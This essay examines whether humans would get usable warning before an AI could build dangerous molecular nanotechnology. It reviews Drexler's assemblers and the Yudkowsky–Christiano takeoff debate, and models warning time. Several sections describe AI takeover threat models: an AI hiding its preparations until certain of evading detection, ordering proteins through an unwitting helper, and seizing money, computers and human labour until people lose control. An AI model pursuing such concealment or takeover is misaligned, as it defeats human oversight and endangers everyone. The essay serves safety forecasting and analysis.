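# Would There Be Any Warning Between an AI That Can Design Dangerous Nanotechnology and One That Has Built It?

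## What the question means: designing, building and usable warning

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things with machines far smaller than a living cell that would place molecules, or even single atoms, in chosen positions. Nobody has built such a machine. The idea comes up in AI safety because some forecasters expect a very capable AI to design dangerous nanotechnology, meaning microscopic devices that could harm people on a large scale. These devices are usually imagined as self-copying. Forecasters disagree about whether anyone would notice before the devices existed.

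Suppose that in March, engineers at an AI company discover that their newest system can produce a complete plan for a device of this kind, and that the device would work if built as specified. So far the device exists only as a plan in a file. A government official calls the company and asks how long it will be before the device is built.

The engineers might say years, if the device needs tools that no laboratory owns and a long run of experiments to get them. They might say weeks, if the AI could use existing equipment and get everything right the first time. Or they might have to admit that the system has probably had this ability since January, and that they don't know what it has been doing since. The official is asking about the gap between design capability (being able to produce a plan for a device that would work if built) and execution (building the device and using it in the physical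 world).

### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Molecular Engineering* (1981) that people who learned to design proteins could go on to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he contrasted "bulk technology", which handles atoms in huge groups whether the product is a flint axe or a computer chip, with a molecular technology that would handle them individually. The central machine was the assembler, a device able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Its model was the ribosome, the part of a cell that follows instructions encoded in RNA to link small molecules into proteins. The assembler would have a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, conveyors to bring in raw material, and a reader that turned the bumps on a tape-like molecule into movements of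 the arm.

If an assembler can build almost anything, it can build another assembler. Drexler imagined a self-copying system of a billion atoms, with an arm that places a million atoms a second, so that each copy takes a thousand seconds. If only the original machine made copies, it would make thirty-six in ten hours and need a century to produce a speck of them. If the copies also copied themselves, the number would double every thousand seconds, reaching 2^(*t*/1000) after *t* seconds. There would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, and they would weigh a ton in less than a day, provided the raw material and energy lasted.

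If each atom weighs about as much as a carbon atom, the 68 billion machines at ten hours weigh a little over a milligram altogether. Their total weight reaches a ton about eight hours later. There would be almost nothing to see for more than half of the process, so any useful warning would have to come before the first machine worked.

Drexler published the technical version of the proposal in *Nanosystems* (1992). He worked through the physics (heat vibration, friction, placement errors, radiation damage), then designs for bearings, gears, mechanical computers and whole manufacturing systems. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by pushing molecules together with a positioned tool. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the performance Drexler had in mind: positioning to about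 a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), more than a million operations per second in each device, and production equipment that could double its own stock in under three hours.

*Nanosystems* also has a chapter on how to get there in stages. Builders would start with devices that work in liquid and only later reach stiff, diamond-like machinery in an inert environment. A person or an AI would have to build each stage, so somebody else might see it.

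Drexler's picture of the end product has since changed. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has long promoted the field, cites 2004 work by Chris Phoenix and Drexler that favoured desktop factories over microscopic self-copying machines. Open Philanthropy adds that tiny machines able to consume the Earth's resources, if they are possible, would need to be designed deliberately and are unlikely to arise by accident from a factory. AI is relevant partly because it could be the designer.

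### What it is not, and how far it has got

Most of what is now called nanotechnology does not involve assemblers. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the word by size, as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. That definition includes carbon nanotubes, which are a material and don't build anything. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, complains that the term "got hijacked" to fund research into inert products of this sort. Searching for the word is therefore a poor way to look for warning signs.

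Engineered biology is closer to molecular nanotechnology, since cells run on molecular machines. But biotechnologists work by changing genes, whereas Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* presents molecular nanotechnology as an alternative to biotechnology, or a replacement for it. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, and ribosomes can build only folded chains. An assembler made of tougher materials would escape those limits. However, a bacterium has the great advantage of already being able to copy itself, while the builder of an assembler would have to get self-copying to work from scratch.

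The two fields do meet at protein design. Drexler's preferred route begins with designed proteins, and the difficulty of designing them held it up for forty years. Drexler writes that AI has now largely removed that obstacle, though the chain of developments beyond it "remains long".

The closest anyone has come to mechanosynthesis by machine is a series of experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that images surfaces atom by atom, operating at four degrees above absolute zero. They fixed custom-made molecules to one surface, each carrying a two-carbon fragment, and moved a silicon surface towards them until a fragment bonded to a prepared spot on the silicon. Their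 largest pattern contained eighteen carbon atoms, and their longest chain had four.

Individual steps came out as intended between 84 and 97 percent of the time. That is remarkable chemistry, but a machine would need far greater reliability. At 93 percent a step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. The operators can inspect each result before continuing. The company's companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), covers both adding and removing atoms, and *Mechanosynthesis*, an account of the experiments on a cryonics website, describes how the team spotted an unwanted silicon atom and removed it. The cryonics account is sympathetic to Drexler but says that none of this amounts to an assembler. Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms, and scientists have not settled whether a general-purpose machine of this kind is physically possible.

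### How AI changes the forecast

The question of warning arises mainly because AI might speed up development beyond the pace of those experiments. Three terms are central to that argument. *Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years.

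The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects that a large population of superhuman AI systems, a year or two into improving themselves, would probably have molecular nanotechnology or something as exotic. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, splits that forecast into two claims. The first is about how capable AI systems become once they automate AI research, and Epoch AI finds very rapid improvement plausible. The second is about how hard a particular technology is to develop with a given supply of AI workers and equipment, which Epoch AI finds almost nobody has studied.

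Its suggested remedy is to name a specific technology, fix some assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the time or resources required. One could assume, for example, a billion AI systems, each as good as the top human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, that result doesn't carry over to superintelligence, but it at least narrows the argument to what the extra intelligence would have to contribute. So even proof that a fast takeoff was coming would leave the official's question open. The official would know how soon a superb designer might exist, but not how long that designer would need to build the technology.

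### Two chances to notice

People could get warning before any AI can design dangerous nanotechnology. A precursor system, meaning a weaker AI that can do part of what the dangerous one does, might design simple molecular machines well and complicated ones badly, and someone might infer that a later AI will be able to design the complicated ones well. People could also get warning after the design exists but before the device works, because whoever builds it has to obtain materials, run equipment and deal with failed prototypes.

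The claim that there would be no warning requires that people get no notice before an AI can design the technology and none during the build. An argument against one kind of notice supports only half of the claim, but can easily be mistaken for an argument for all of it. Evidence that AI ability can jump abruptly counts against notice before design but doesn't shorten the build. Showing that an AI could manage a one-shot build (a new device that works first time, with no new experiments) would remove most of the notice during the build, but people might by then have had three years of precursor systems to learn from.

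Having two chances to get warning helps less if both tend to fail together. Suppose there is an even chance of getting no notice before design, and an even chance of getting none during the build. (The figures are invented.) If the two failures are independent, the chance of getting no notice at all is one in four. If they always happen together, it is one in two. They probably aren't independent, because a takeoff so fast that precursor systems come and go within weeks also ends with an AI far better at planning a quick and quiet build. If people miss the early signs, then, they are more likely to miss the late ones too.

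### Usable warning

Noticing is of little use without time to act. Usable warning is the time left over once the response is done:

**usable warning = time harm becomes irreversible − time a sign is recognised − time a response takes**

Suppose a build takes six months, and harm becomes irreversible the moment the device works. Somebody recognises a sign of the build four months in, but stopping it takes three months, including the time to establish the facts, get legal authority and find the right building. Usable warning is 6 − 4 − 3, or minus one month, because the response finishes a month after the device works, despite two months' notice.

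Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If people recognised the sign at month two, they would have a month to spare. With the original recognition date, a response that took one month instead of three would also leave a month to spare. If a precursor system had alarmed people three months before the build began, usable warning would be 6 + 3 − 3, or six months.

Under this definition, warning begins only when the danger is "recognised". An odd purchase order may sit in a supplier's records from the first week, but it doesn't count until somebody understands what it means. Warning lasts until the danger is "irreversible", which can be later than the day the device is finished, since the police can still seize a device inside a locked laboratory. For a self-copying device at large, the distinction between finished and irreversible would add only a matter of hours at Drexler's doubling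 rate.

### Where the positions part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, is the best-known advocate of the view that there would be no usable warning. On this view, an AI would suddenly gain the ability to design dangerous nanotechnology, keep quiet about it, and build so quickly that the first thing anyone saw would be the harm itself. Other forecasters expect weaker AI systems to come first and to alert people through their successes or failures. Others think that even a design that looked perfect would take long enough to build in the laboratory for somebody to notice.

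The disagreement comes down to four points, and the formula shows how much each matters. One is whether AI ability grows gradually or suddenly, which determines whether there is anything to recognise before the build starts. If growth is gradual, the sign can come years before the build, and a fairly slow response will be enough.

How long the build takes depends largely on the experiments it needs. In 1986, Drexler argued that experiments would slow AI engineers down, but less than one might expect, because assemblers work to exact specifications and could run a million ordinary experiments at once. That may be right about the second generation of machines, but whoever builds the first assembler will have no assemblers to help.

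An AI that hid its preparations well could delay people's recognition of them from month two to month five without speeding up the work, although hiding them might also slow the work.

Human response time is the one term that people can shorten in advance, by deciding who will act and on what evidence. It can also outweigh the others. Someone who thinks governments would need a year to agree on what to do will see no usable warning in a six-month build, even if people recognise the sign on the first day.

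## The case that there would be no warning

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and his frequent co-author Nate Soares is its president. They write about whether people would survive superintelligence, and neither has made an argument specifically about usable warning. They think speed matters less to survival than readers tend to assume. But most of what a no-warning argument needs is in their work, beginning with a chapter from 2008.

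### A build that takes about a week

In that chapter, written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person but can act on the world only through slow human beings. Such an AI would look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to move matter on a large scale at a speed closer to that of its own thinking. Molecular nanotechnology would meet this need, because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts.

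He offered one story of how the AI might get molecular nanotechnology. The AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine, and it obtains them through ordinary commercial services and a helper who doesn't know what they are for. The crude machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has the technology.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week from when the AI could first work out how proteins fold. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week. He therefore suspected that a week was too long, since the AI might well think of something quicker in that time.

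Most of that week is spent waiting for other people to fill and deliver the order, and the estimate assumes the first order works. If the first proteins didn't work as designed and the AI had to redesign and reorder them five times, the build would take about six weeks, and the extra orders would leave more traces.

Yudkowsky repeated nearly the same story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting superintelligence to kill everyone. He called it his "lower-bound model" of how that could happen. A lower bound describes the least an AI could do, not what it would choose to do. If a human can think up a workable route, a much better mind could use it too and would probably find faster ones. Showing that a superintelligence would do something different is therefore no comfort.

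But the scenario is a lower bound only if it is achievable, and it isn't if even the cleverest designer would need a long run of experiments to get from a first batch of proteins to working nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI whose path is blocked would take another. That is a fair reply to the claim that the AI couldn't succeed, but a weaker one to the claim that it would take a long time, because the AI may have to try a path to learn that it is blocked.

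In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with a long online supplement. In one part of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they call it their "best guess" that a superintelligence could work out advanced nanotechnology. They argue that such technology is possible because algae already exist, and algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day. They see the rest as mainly a problem of thinking, with a testing phase that needn't be very long.

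*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement, gives Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting testing to be short. They argue that an AI could run many tests at once and accept messy results, because it would have plenty of thinking capacity to untangle them. It could also build tools that make later tests faster. Both methods would shorten the experiments but not eliminate them, so they support a build of weeks or months better than the one-shot week of 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares have also become more cautious about the speed of thought. They now say that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, which would fit about 190 years of human thinking into a week.

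The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It* does not assume a general ability to build with atomic precision, and the book's supplement describes the guess about nanotechnology as not critical to the argument. Proof that nanotechnology takes decades would therefore answer the 2008 scenario but would not affect the book's conclusion.

### Four premises

The conclusion that there would be no warning depends on four premises. Yudkowsky has stated a version of each, but the conclusion requires more specific versions than his.

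| Premise | What Yudkowsky states | What the conclusion also needs (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability crosses a threshold quickly | Sharp jumps in intelligence are likely | The jump includes design capability, so nobody first sees an AI design simpler molecular machines |
| Building is fast | About a week (2008); testing needn't take long (2025) | The build ends before people can both recognise it and respond |
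| Preparation goes unseen | An AI that might get caught waits, and one that is certain of hiding acts | Suppliers, laboratory staff and investigators miss the signs, as well as the AI's operators |
| The first success is decisive | People get one "first critical try" | Nobody can contain the first working device |

In 2008 he held the first premise with some caution, writing that he had no precise calculation, only an opinion that sharp jumps were the most likely outcome. He wanted plans that would do no harm if the jumps never came. Seventeen years later, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, he and Soares call a very fast takeoff "decently likely" and add that their case for extinction doesn't need one. The case for no warning does need a very fast takeoff, or at least something equally abrupt.

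The third premise comes mainly from a written debate about takeoff between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI's effects to build up over years. Yudkowsky told him that an AI able to hide 95 percent of its actions would do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, but an AI certain it could hide everything would strike. A small gain in ability would thus completely change the AI's behaviour.

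He also described a precursor system that its developers choose to keep hidden. Suppose a company's AI can design molecular factories, but only mediocre ones. The company knows that a demonstration would bring unwelcome attention and that the mediocre factories can't achieve anything decisive, so it waits. The company has warning in this case, but also a motive not to share it. When the official telephones the company in March, its engineers might prefer not to answer questions.

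On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin* that we can learn all sorts of things beforehand from weaker systems, since we survive our mistakes with them. But he argues that we would learn what we most need to know from the first system powerful enough to kill us, when it would be too late to use the knowledge. He also writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's AI chips, because people would notice. The same would presumably hold if building nanotechnology took a thousand visible failures.

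He and Soares make a similar argument about alarming accidents in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). They argue that an AI strong enough to win wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survive would come from a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson, for instance that the danger lies in terrorists getting hold of AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preparing for a warning shot* describes the expectation of no warning shots as common in early AI safety arguments, but says that this expectation looks weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

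### Why a precursor might change very little

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 95 percent of a later system's technology need not have even 10 percent of its effect. This is his reply to the natural objection that technology comes in steps, so a nearly-as-good AI should arrive first and have nearly as large an effect. He agrees that there will be precursors, and told Christiano that however fast the takeoff, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one.

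Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee's brain has the same large structures as a human brain, and the most obvious difference is that ours is three or four times bigger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the planet and have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change to a brain can produce many new skills at once, including some, such as nuclear engineering, that evolution never selected for.

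Christiano answered that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump suddenly. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will make whatever gains are available at each step. Yudkowsky replied that his point didn't depend on what evolution selected for, because if small changes with enormous consequences exist, AI developers can run into one too.

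Both arguments seem right as far as they go, but the comparison between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show how much warning there would be. The human leap was quick only by the standards of evolution. Our species existed for about 300,000 years before anyone went to the Moon, which would have been ample notice for an observer living at our pace. The comparison supports a warning time of days only if we also assume that an AI would pass through its own equivalent of those years very fast.

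The Wright brothers illustrate a different kind of jump. The prototypes they built before their first powered aeroplane couldn't fly under power at all, even slowly. Yudkowsky also notes that the project was small compared with everything the world was spending on transport, so someone watching where most of the investment went would have missed it. But the comparison partly counts against him, because although the brothers went abruptly from not flying to flying, they flew badly at first. Their first flight lasted twelve seconds and covered 120 feet, and years passed before aeroplanes mattered in war.

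A single case of this kind is enough to support Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that a technical precursor doesn't guarantee a proportionate effect. He told Christiano that he was only describing futures that nobody has ruled out. No list of examples can establish his stronger claim, that such futures are the most likely. He made his fullest attempt to support it eight years before that exchange, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), where he tried to work out what an AI gains by investing its abilities in improving itself but left several of the central questions open.

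### The atomic pile

The clearest model of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation.

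Suppose that a steady source also adds *S* neutrons in every generation. If the pile contains *N* neutrons now, it will contain *kN* + *S* in the next generation. When *k* is below 1, the number settles at the level where the source exactly makes up for the losses:

***N* = *S* / (1 − *k*)**

At *k* = 0.9 that is 10 *S*, at 0.99 it is 100 *S*, and at 0.999 it is 1,000 *S*. At *k* = 1.001 the number grows without limit instead of settling, and once the source is negligible it doubles about every 693 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.001). Two piles that begin with no neutrons would develop as follows.

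| Generations | Neutrons at *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons at *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 *S* | 105 *S* |
| 693 | 500 *S* | 1,000 *S* |
| 2,000 | 865 *S* | 6,382 *S* |
| 6,930 | 999 *S* | about 1,018,000 *S* |

After a hundred generations, an observer could hardly tell the two piles apart. By the end, one has about a thousand times as many neutrons as the other, although their multiplication factors differ by only a fifth of a percent and the physics is the same in both.

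Yudkowsky thinks progress from recursive self-improvement may die away if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and compound if it leads to slightly more than one. Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the mediocre one might come a month earlier, or an hour.

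The first pile crossed the threshold without doing harm. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006 and let the reaction run for twenty-eight minutes. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down.

Fermi had time to do so because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons emerge the instant an atom splits, but about 0.65 percent come from the radioactive fragments, seconds or more later. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the chain reaction needed these delayed neutrons to keep growing, so it grew at their pace. A generation of prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, lasts about a thousandth of a second in graphite. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the same factor would have doubled the count in a little over a second. If Fermi had raised the factor by about another 0.65 percent,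 prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the growth.

So a threshold can be real and still leave time to act, as long as the loop depends on a slow step. For AI, the counterpart of a delayed neutron might be a training run that takes weeks or a chip factory that takes years to build. People have some time after the threshold if an AI can't improve much without those, but they may not if it can find enough improvements in its software alone.

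Fermi also knew in advance where the threshold was. As *k* approaches 1, the reciprocal of the neutron level, (1 − *k*)/*S*, falls in a straight line towards zero. Physicists who know this equation get excellent warning, because they can measure a growing pile while it is still harmless and work out roughly when it will go critical. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports the measurements Fermi's team made during construction. On the day the pile went critical, he announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would start a climb that didn't level off.

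Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and it strengthens their point about AI. Nobody has an equation for intelligence, so nobody can tell how close today's systems are to a threshold. That is a good reason not to be reassured by smooth progress, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that the threshold exists or is sharp.

The history of the bomb shows that a long delay can follow a sudden threshold. Fermi's pile took minutes to cross the critical threshold in December 1942, but the first test explosion came more than two and a half years later, in July 1945. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people and needed that time largely to build factories and make enough bomb material. An AI that needed only small quantities of ordered material might avoid most of that delay, but the argument for this has to rest on the premise that building is fast, not on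 how suddenly the threshold is crossed.

### Nothing in the news, nothing in the growth figures

Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that improved steadily might have no visible effect until late, because society doesn't respond smoothly. He said, for example, that nobody should have expected a newspaper story a year before 11 September 2001 that was one-tenth as big, about a smaller plane and a hundred deaths. He added that some smaller precursor wouldn't surprise him, but that the world's reaction would still have jumped. There was a precursor of sorts in 1993, when terrorists set off a bomb beneath the World Trade Center and killed six people. The reaction in 2001 was far greater.

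Under the definition of usable warning, this is a case where a sign existed but too few people understood it. It is better evidence for Yudkowsky's pessimism about people than for the claim that there would be no sign.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about economic growth as a warning sign. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year, a rate at which output takes fourteen years to double, until everybody suddenly dies. If he is right, there would be no year of extraordinary growth to alert anyone.

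He thinks growth is held back mostly by rules and institutions. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day. An AI that did it in an hour would hardly change when patients got the vaccine, because nearly all of the wait is for testing, approval and production. Similarly, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale. An AI that builds its own nanotechnology needs no approval, so its abilities would not show up in the economy beforehand.

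Christiano found this frustratingly hard to argue with. Ordinary years don't support a theory that everything will look ordinary until the last moment, because his own theory allows for ordinary years too. He and Yudkowsky spent much of their exchange looking for a bet they could settle before the end of the world, with little success. Yudkowsky did name one observation that would count for Christiano's side. He said that if AI became so widespread that it clearly pushed world growth to 10 percent, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, although it wouldn't strictly contradict his own view.

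Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the record so far. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated sudden jumps with the economist Robin Hanson, who defended a much smoother picture of progress. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone further against Hanson than he himself had predicted. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had done badly over the same years.

### A small project with little computing power

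Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that the dangerous system could be an odd prototype with no close predecessor, off to one side of an industry spending a trillion dollars on AI. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes developed a detailed version of this idea.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain than like today's language models. It might need very little computing power, perhaps a single chip for the equivalent of one human mind. A small group could then develop it without huge data centres or budgets, and it might look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent. People who tracked the leading language models would be tracking the wrong technology. Byrnes concludes that safety researchers have to prepare long before the new approach looks promising to everyone else.

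This is arguably a stronger argument against early warning than the atomic pile, because it doesn't require a sudden jump in the systems people are watching. It does assume that the new approach exists and is cheap, which nobody can yet check, and that the large companies don't get there first with a more expensive one.

Byrnes doesn't think the conclusion depends on exotic nanotechnology either. He argued that even if such technology were impossible, a superintelligence could within days or weeks obtain large sums of money, break into computers everywhere and induce people to work for it, and could then attack humanity by existing means. A critic objected that the AI would destroy the industry that kept it running, and that developing any technology able to replace that industry would take at least a year of real-world experiments.

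Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone has died and one capable AI remains, running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each chip the robots salvage runs another copy of the AI, and each robot they build speeds up the salvage. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI can take its time rebuilding everything else it needs. The critic accepted that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild, slowly and painfully, but still thought that most AIs would depend on human industry long enough to give people time.

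On Byrnes's account, the slow work of building nanotechnology comes after the harm. The harm becomes irreversible when people lose control, which could be years before any molecular machine works, and a long, conspicuous build gives no warning if nobody is left to notice it. Proof that nanotechnology takes ten years to build would rule out Yudkowsky's one-week timeline but not Byrnes's scenario. It would still be good news for the official on the telephone, who asked only how long the device in the file would take to build.

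## The case that weaker AI systems would give notice first

Paul Christiano thinks that an AI able to build dangerous nanotechnology in a week would not be the first AI that mattered. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that earlier systems could do practically the same things. If such an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first.

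In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano applied this to nanotechnology. He expects that by the time AI can use nanotechnology to overpower people, other AI systems will either have killed them "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He thinks Yudkowsky's stories describe what would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI.

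If AI had already transformed research, the official on the telephone would have had plenty of strange news from laboratories before making the call. If an earlier AI had killed people by existing means, nanotechnology would surprise nobody, but only because the harm had already come, perhaps without notice. Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's particular story than it is a reason to expect a warning.

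Robin Hanson defended an older version of this argument when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and again, in person, in 2011. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells the history. Hanson expected AI to arrive as industry did, through decades of inventions by many people, each building on earlier ones, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. On that view, AI would not arrive at a single moment that people could miss. But Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be software copies of human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Christiano's version doesn't depend on brain copying, though he is less certain of it than Hanson's successor might be expected to be. According to Alexander, he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

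### Why progress might be smooth

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. So the worse version should come first, and people should feel its effects. He thinks this reasoning has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

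The research group AI Impacts also found large jumps to be uncommon. However, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes jumps in an existing trend, which are rare, from a trend's first move above zero, which has to happen once for everything that starts there. Dangerous nanotechnology seems to start at zero, since nobody has built an assembler of any quality.

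Christiano's argument can still hold despite this objection if we instead measure how long people and AI together would need to produce the technology. Today that may be many decades, and each better AI should shorten it.

Christiano expects the reduction to be steady partly because, in a well-funded field, somebody has usually made the cheap improvements already. He told Yudkowsky that he is therefore surprised when research yields something worth far more than it cost. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that such leaps happen when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, which can happen only once. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and imagined it reaching trillions before the end. He said he would move towards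 Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

Competition makes progress gradual only for the kinds of AI that people are competing to build. Christiano said he didn't really believe in the "weird powerful prototype" that Yudkowsky described. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a cheap and neglected kind of AI, trillions of dollars spent on language models won't produce the intermediate systems leading up to it.

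Another reason is that developers want their systems to be useful, which was Christiano's answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. Alexander illustrates it with a company that makes brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions. They can jump that much only because the company ignored an obvious improvement for years, and AI companies are unlikely to be so careless. Christiano still calls the chimpanzee comparison the best argument on the other side.

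He also expects AI to take over AI research in stages. He denies that "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, because AI will do research much as people do and gradually get better at it. At some point AI will double the pace of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. AI would be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, so the acceleration would start from a familiar pace.

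For Yudkowsky to be right, AI would have to help a little, then stop helping more as it improved, and then suddenly be able to do everything. Alexander doubts this, because junior staff in many laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest parts. He compares the sudden jump to a cliff just out of sight after a thousand miles of gentle slope. There could be one, but someone who predicts a cliff needs more evidence than someone who predicts more slope.

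Christiano said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day started. The delayed gains could arrive all at once. A government that restricted such research to gain time would have to consider that ending the restriction could cause a sudden takeoff.

His account of how early AI would carry out big technical projects may be the most useful part of the argument for warning. He expects developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborations. These would involve many people at first and fewer as automation spread. An early nanotechnology programme run this way would have human staff who knew how far it had got. He also argues that training favours AI systems that show what they can do, which would make it harder for one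 to hide its progress from the staff.

### How much notice smooth progress gives

Suppose that the time an AI needs for a given build halves at a steady rate. A system that needs one day comes five halvings after a system that needs 32 (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). In general, if a halving takes a time *h*, the interval between a system that needs *D* days and a later one that needs *d* days is

**notice = *h* × log₂(*D* / *d*)**

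Both columns below describe perfectly smooth progress. The last row subtracts three months for a response and assumes that people recognise the 32-day system for what it is on the day it appears.

| | Halving every six months | Halving every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice between the 32-day and one-day systems | 2½ years | 10 weeks |
| Usable warning after a three-month response | 2¼ years | minus 3 weeks |

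Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how fast progress will be as well as how continuous it will be. Even if Christiano is right that every system has a slightly weaker predecessor, people could still run out of time.

The AI to worry about is the first one that can finish a build before people stop it, which would come long before any AI could do the job in a day. Suppose people need 90 days from the start of a build to notice it and stop it. They would catch a system that needed 128 days but not its successor, which needs 64. This is what Christiano means when he says that the earlier system would have gone first. It is less comforting than it sounds, because a system that needs 64 days would still succeed. People benefit from the period when every system is still too slow. Going from a build of 1,024 days, nearly three years, to one of 64 takes four halvings, which is two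 years at the slower rate and eight weeks at the faster one.

The rate of progress need not stay constant. In Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky, AI progress might double in twelve months, then in six, then in three. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 24 months. The first six take up all but about eleven days of that, and all later ones would have to fit into the remainder. In reality something, such as a shortage of chips, would interrupt the series, but until then progress speeds up without jumping. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports that he dislikes the usual terms because a "slow takeoff" can be fast.

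Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher closer to Yudkowsky's side, found a further way for smooth progress to cut the notice short. Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) starts from a growth curve that Christiano had himself favoured, in which the rate of progress rises with the square of the level already reached. To compare two such curves, give each a constant *a* for how strongly progress feeds on itself:

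**d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*²**

Here *x* is the level of AI ability and *t* is time in years. The curve reaches infinity after another 1/(*a* *x*) years. If *a* is 1 and *x* is 0.1, that is ten years.

Kosoy suggests that AI designed for self-improvement might follow a second, steeper curve. It would start out worse than ordinary AI, so nobody would rely on it, and later overtake it. Because the two kinds of AI would be equally able where the curves cross, a graph of the best available ability would bend there but not jump. But if *a* is 20 on the new curve (an invented figure), the time remaining would drop from ten years to six months. Somebody extrapolating the old curve would then have nine and a half years less notice than they expected.

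Christiano's model assumes that self-improvement is an ability like any other. Kosoy has theoretical models in which AI becomes good at it unusually early. She also thinks today's AI lacks several key features of human learning and that progress will come in spurts as researchers find them, though she expects this to take longer than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does. She concludes only that a fairly fast takeoff is plausible. Her argument shows that smooth progress so far is weak evidence about how much time is left, unless one also knows that no weaker approach is improving faster and catching up.

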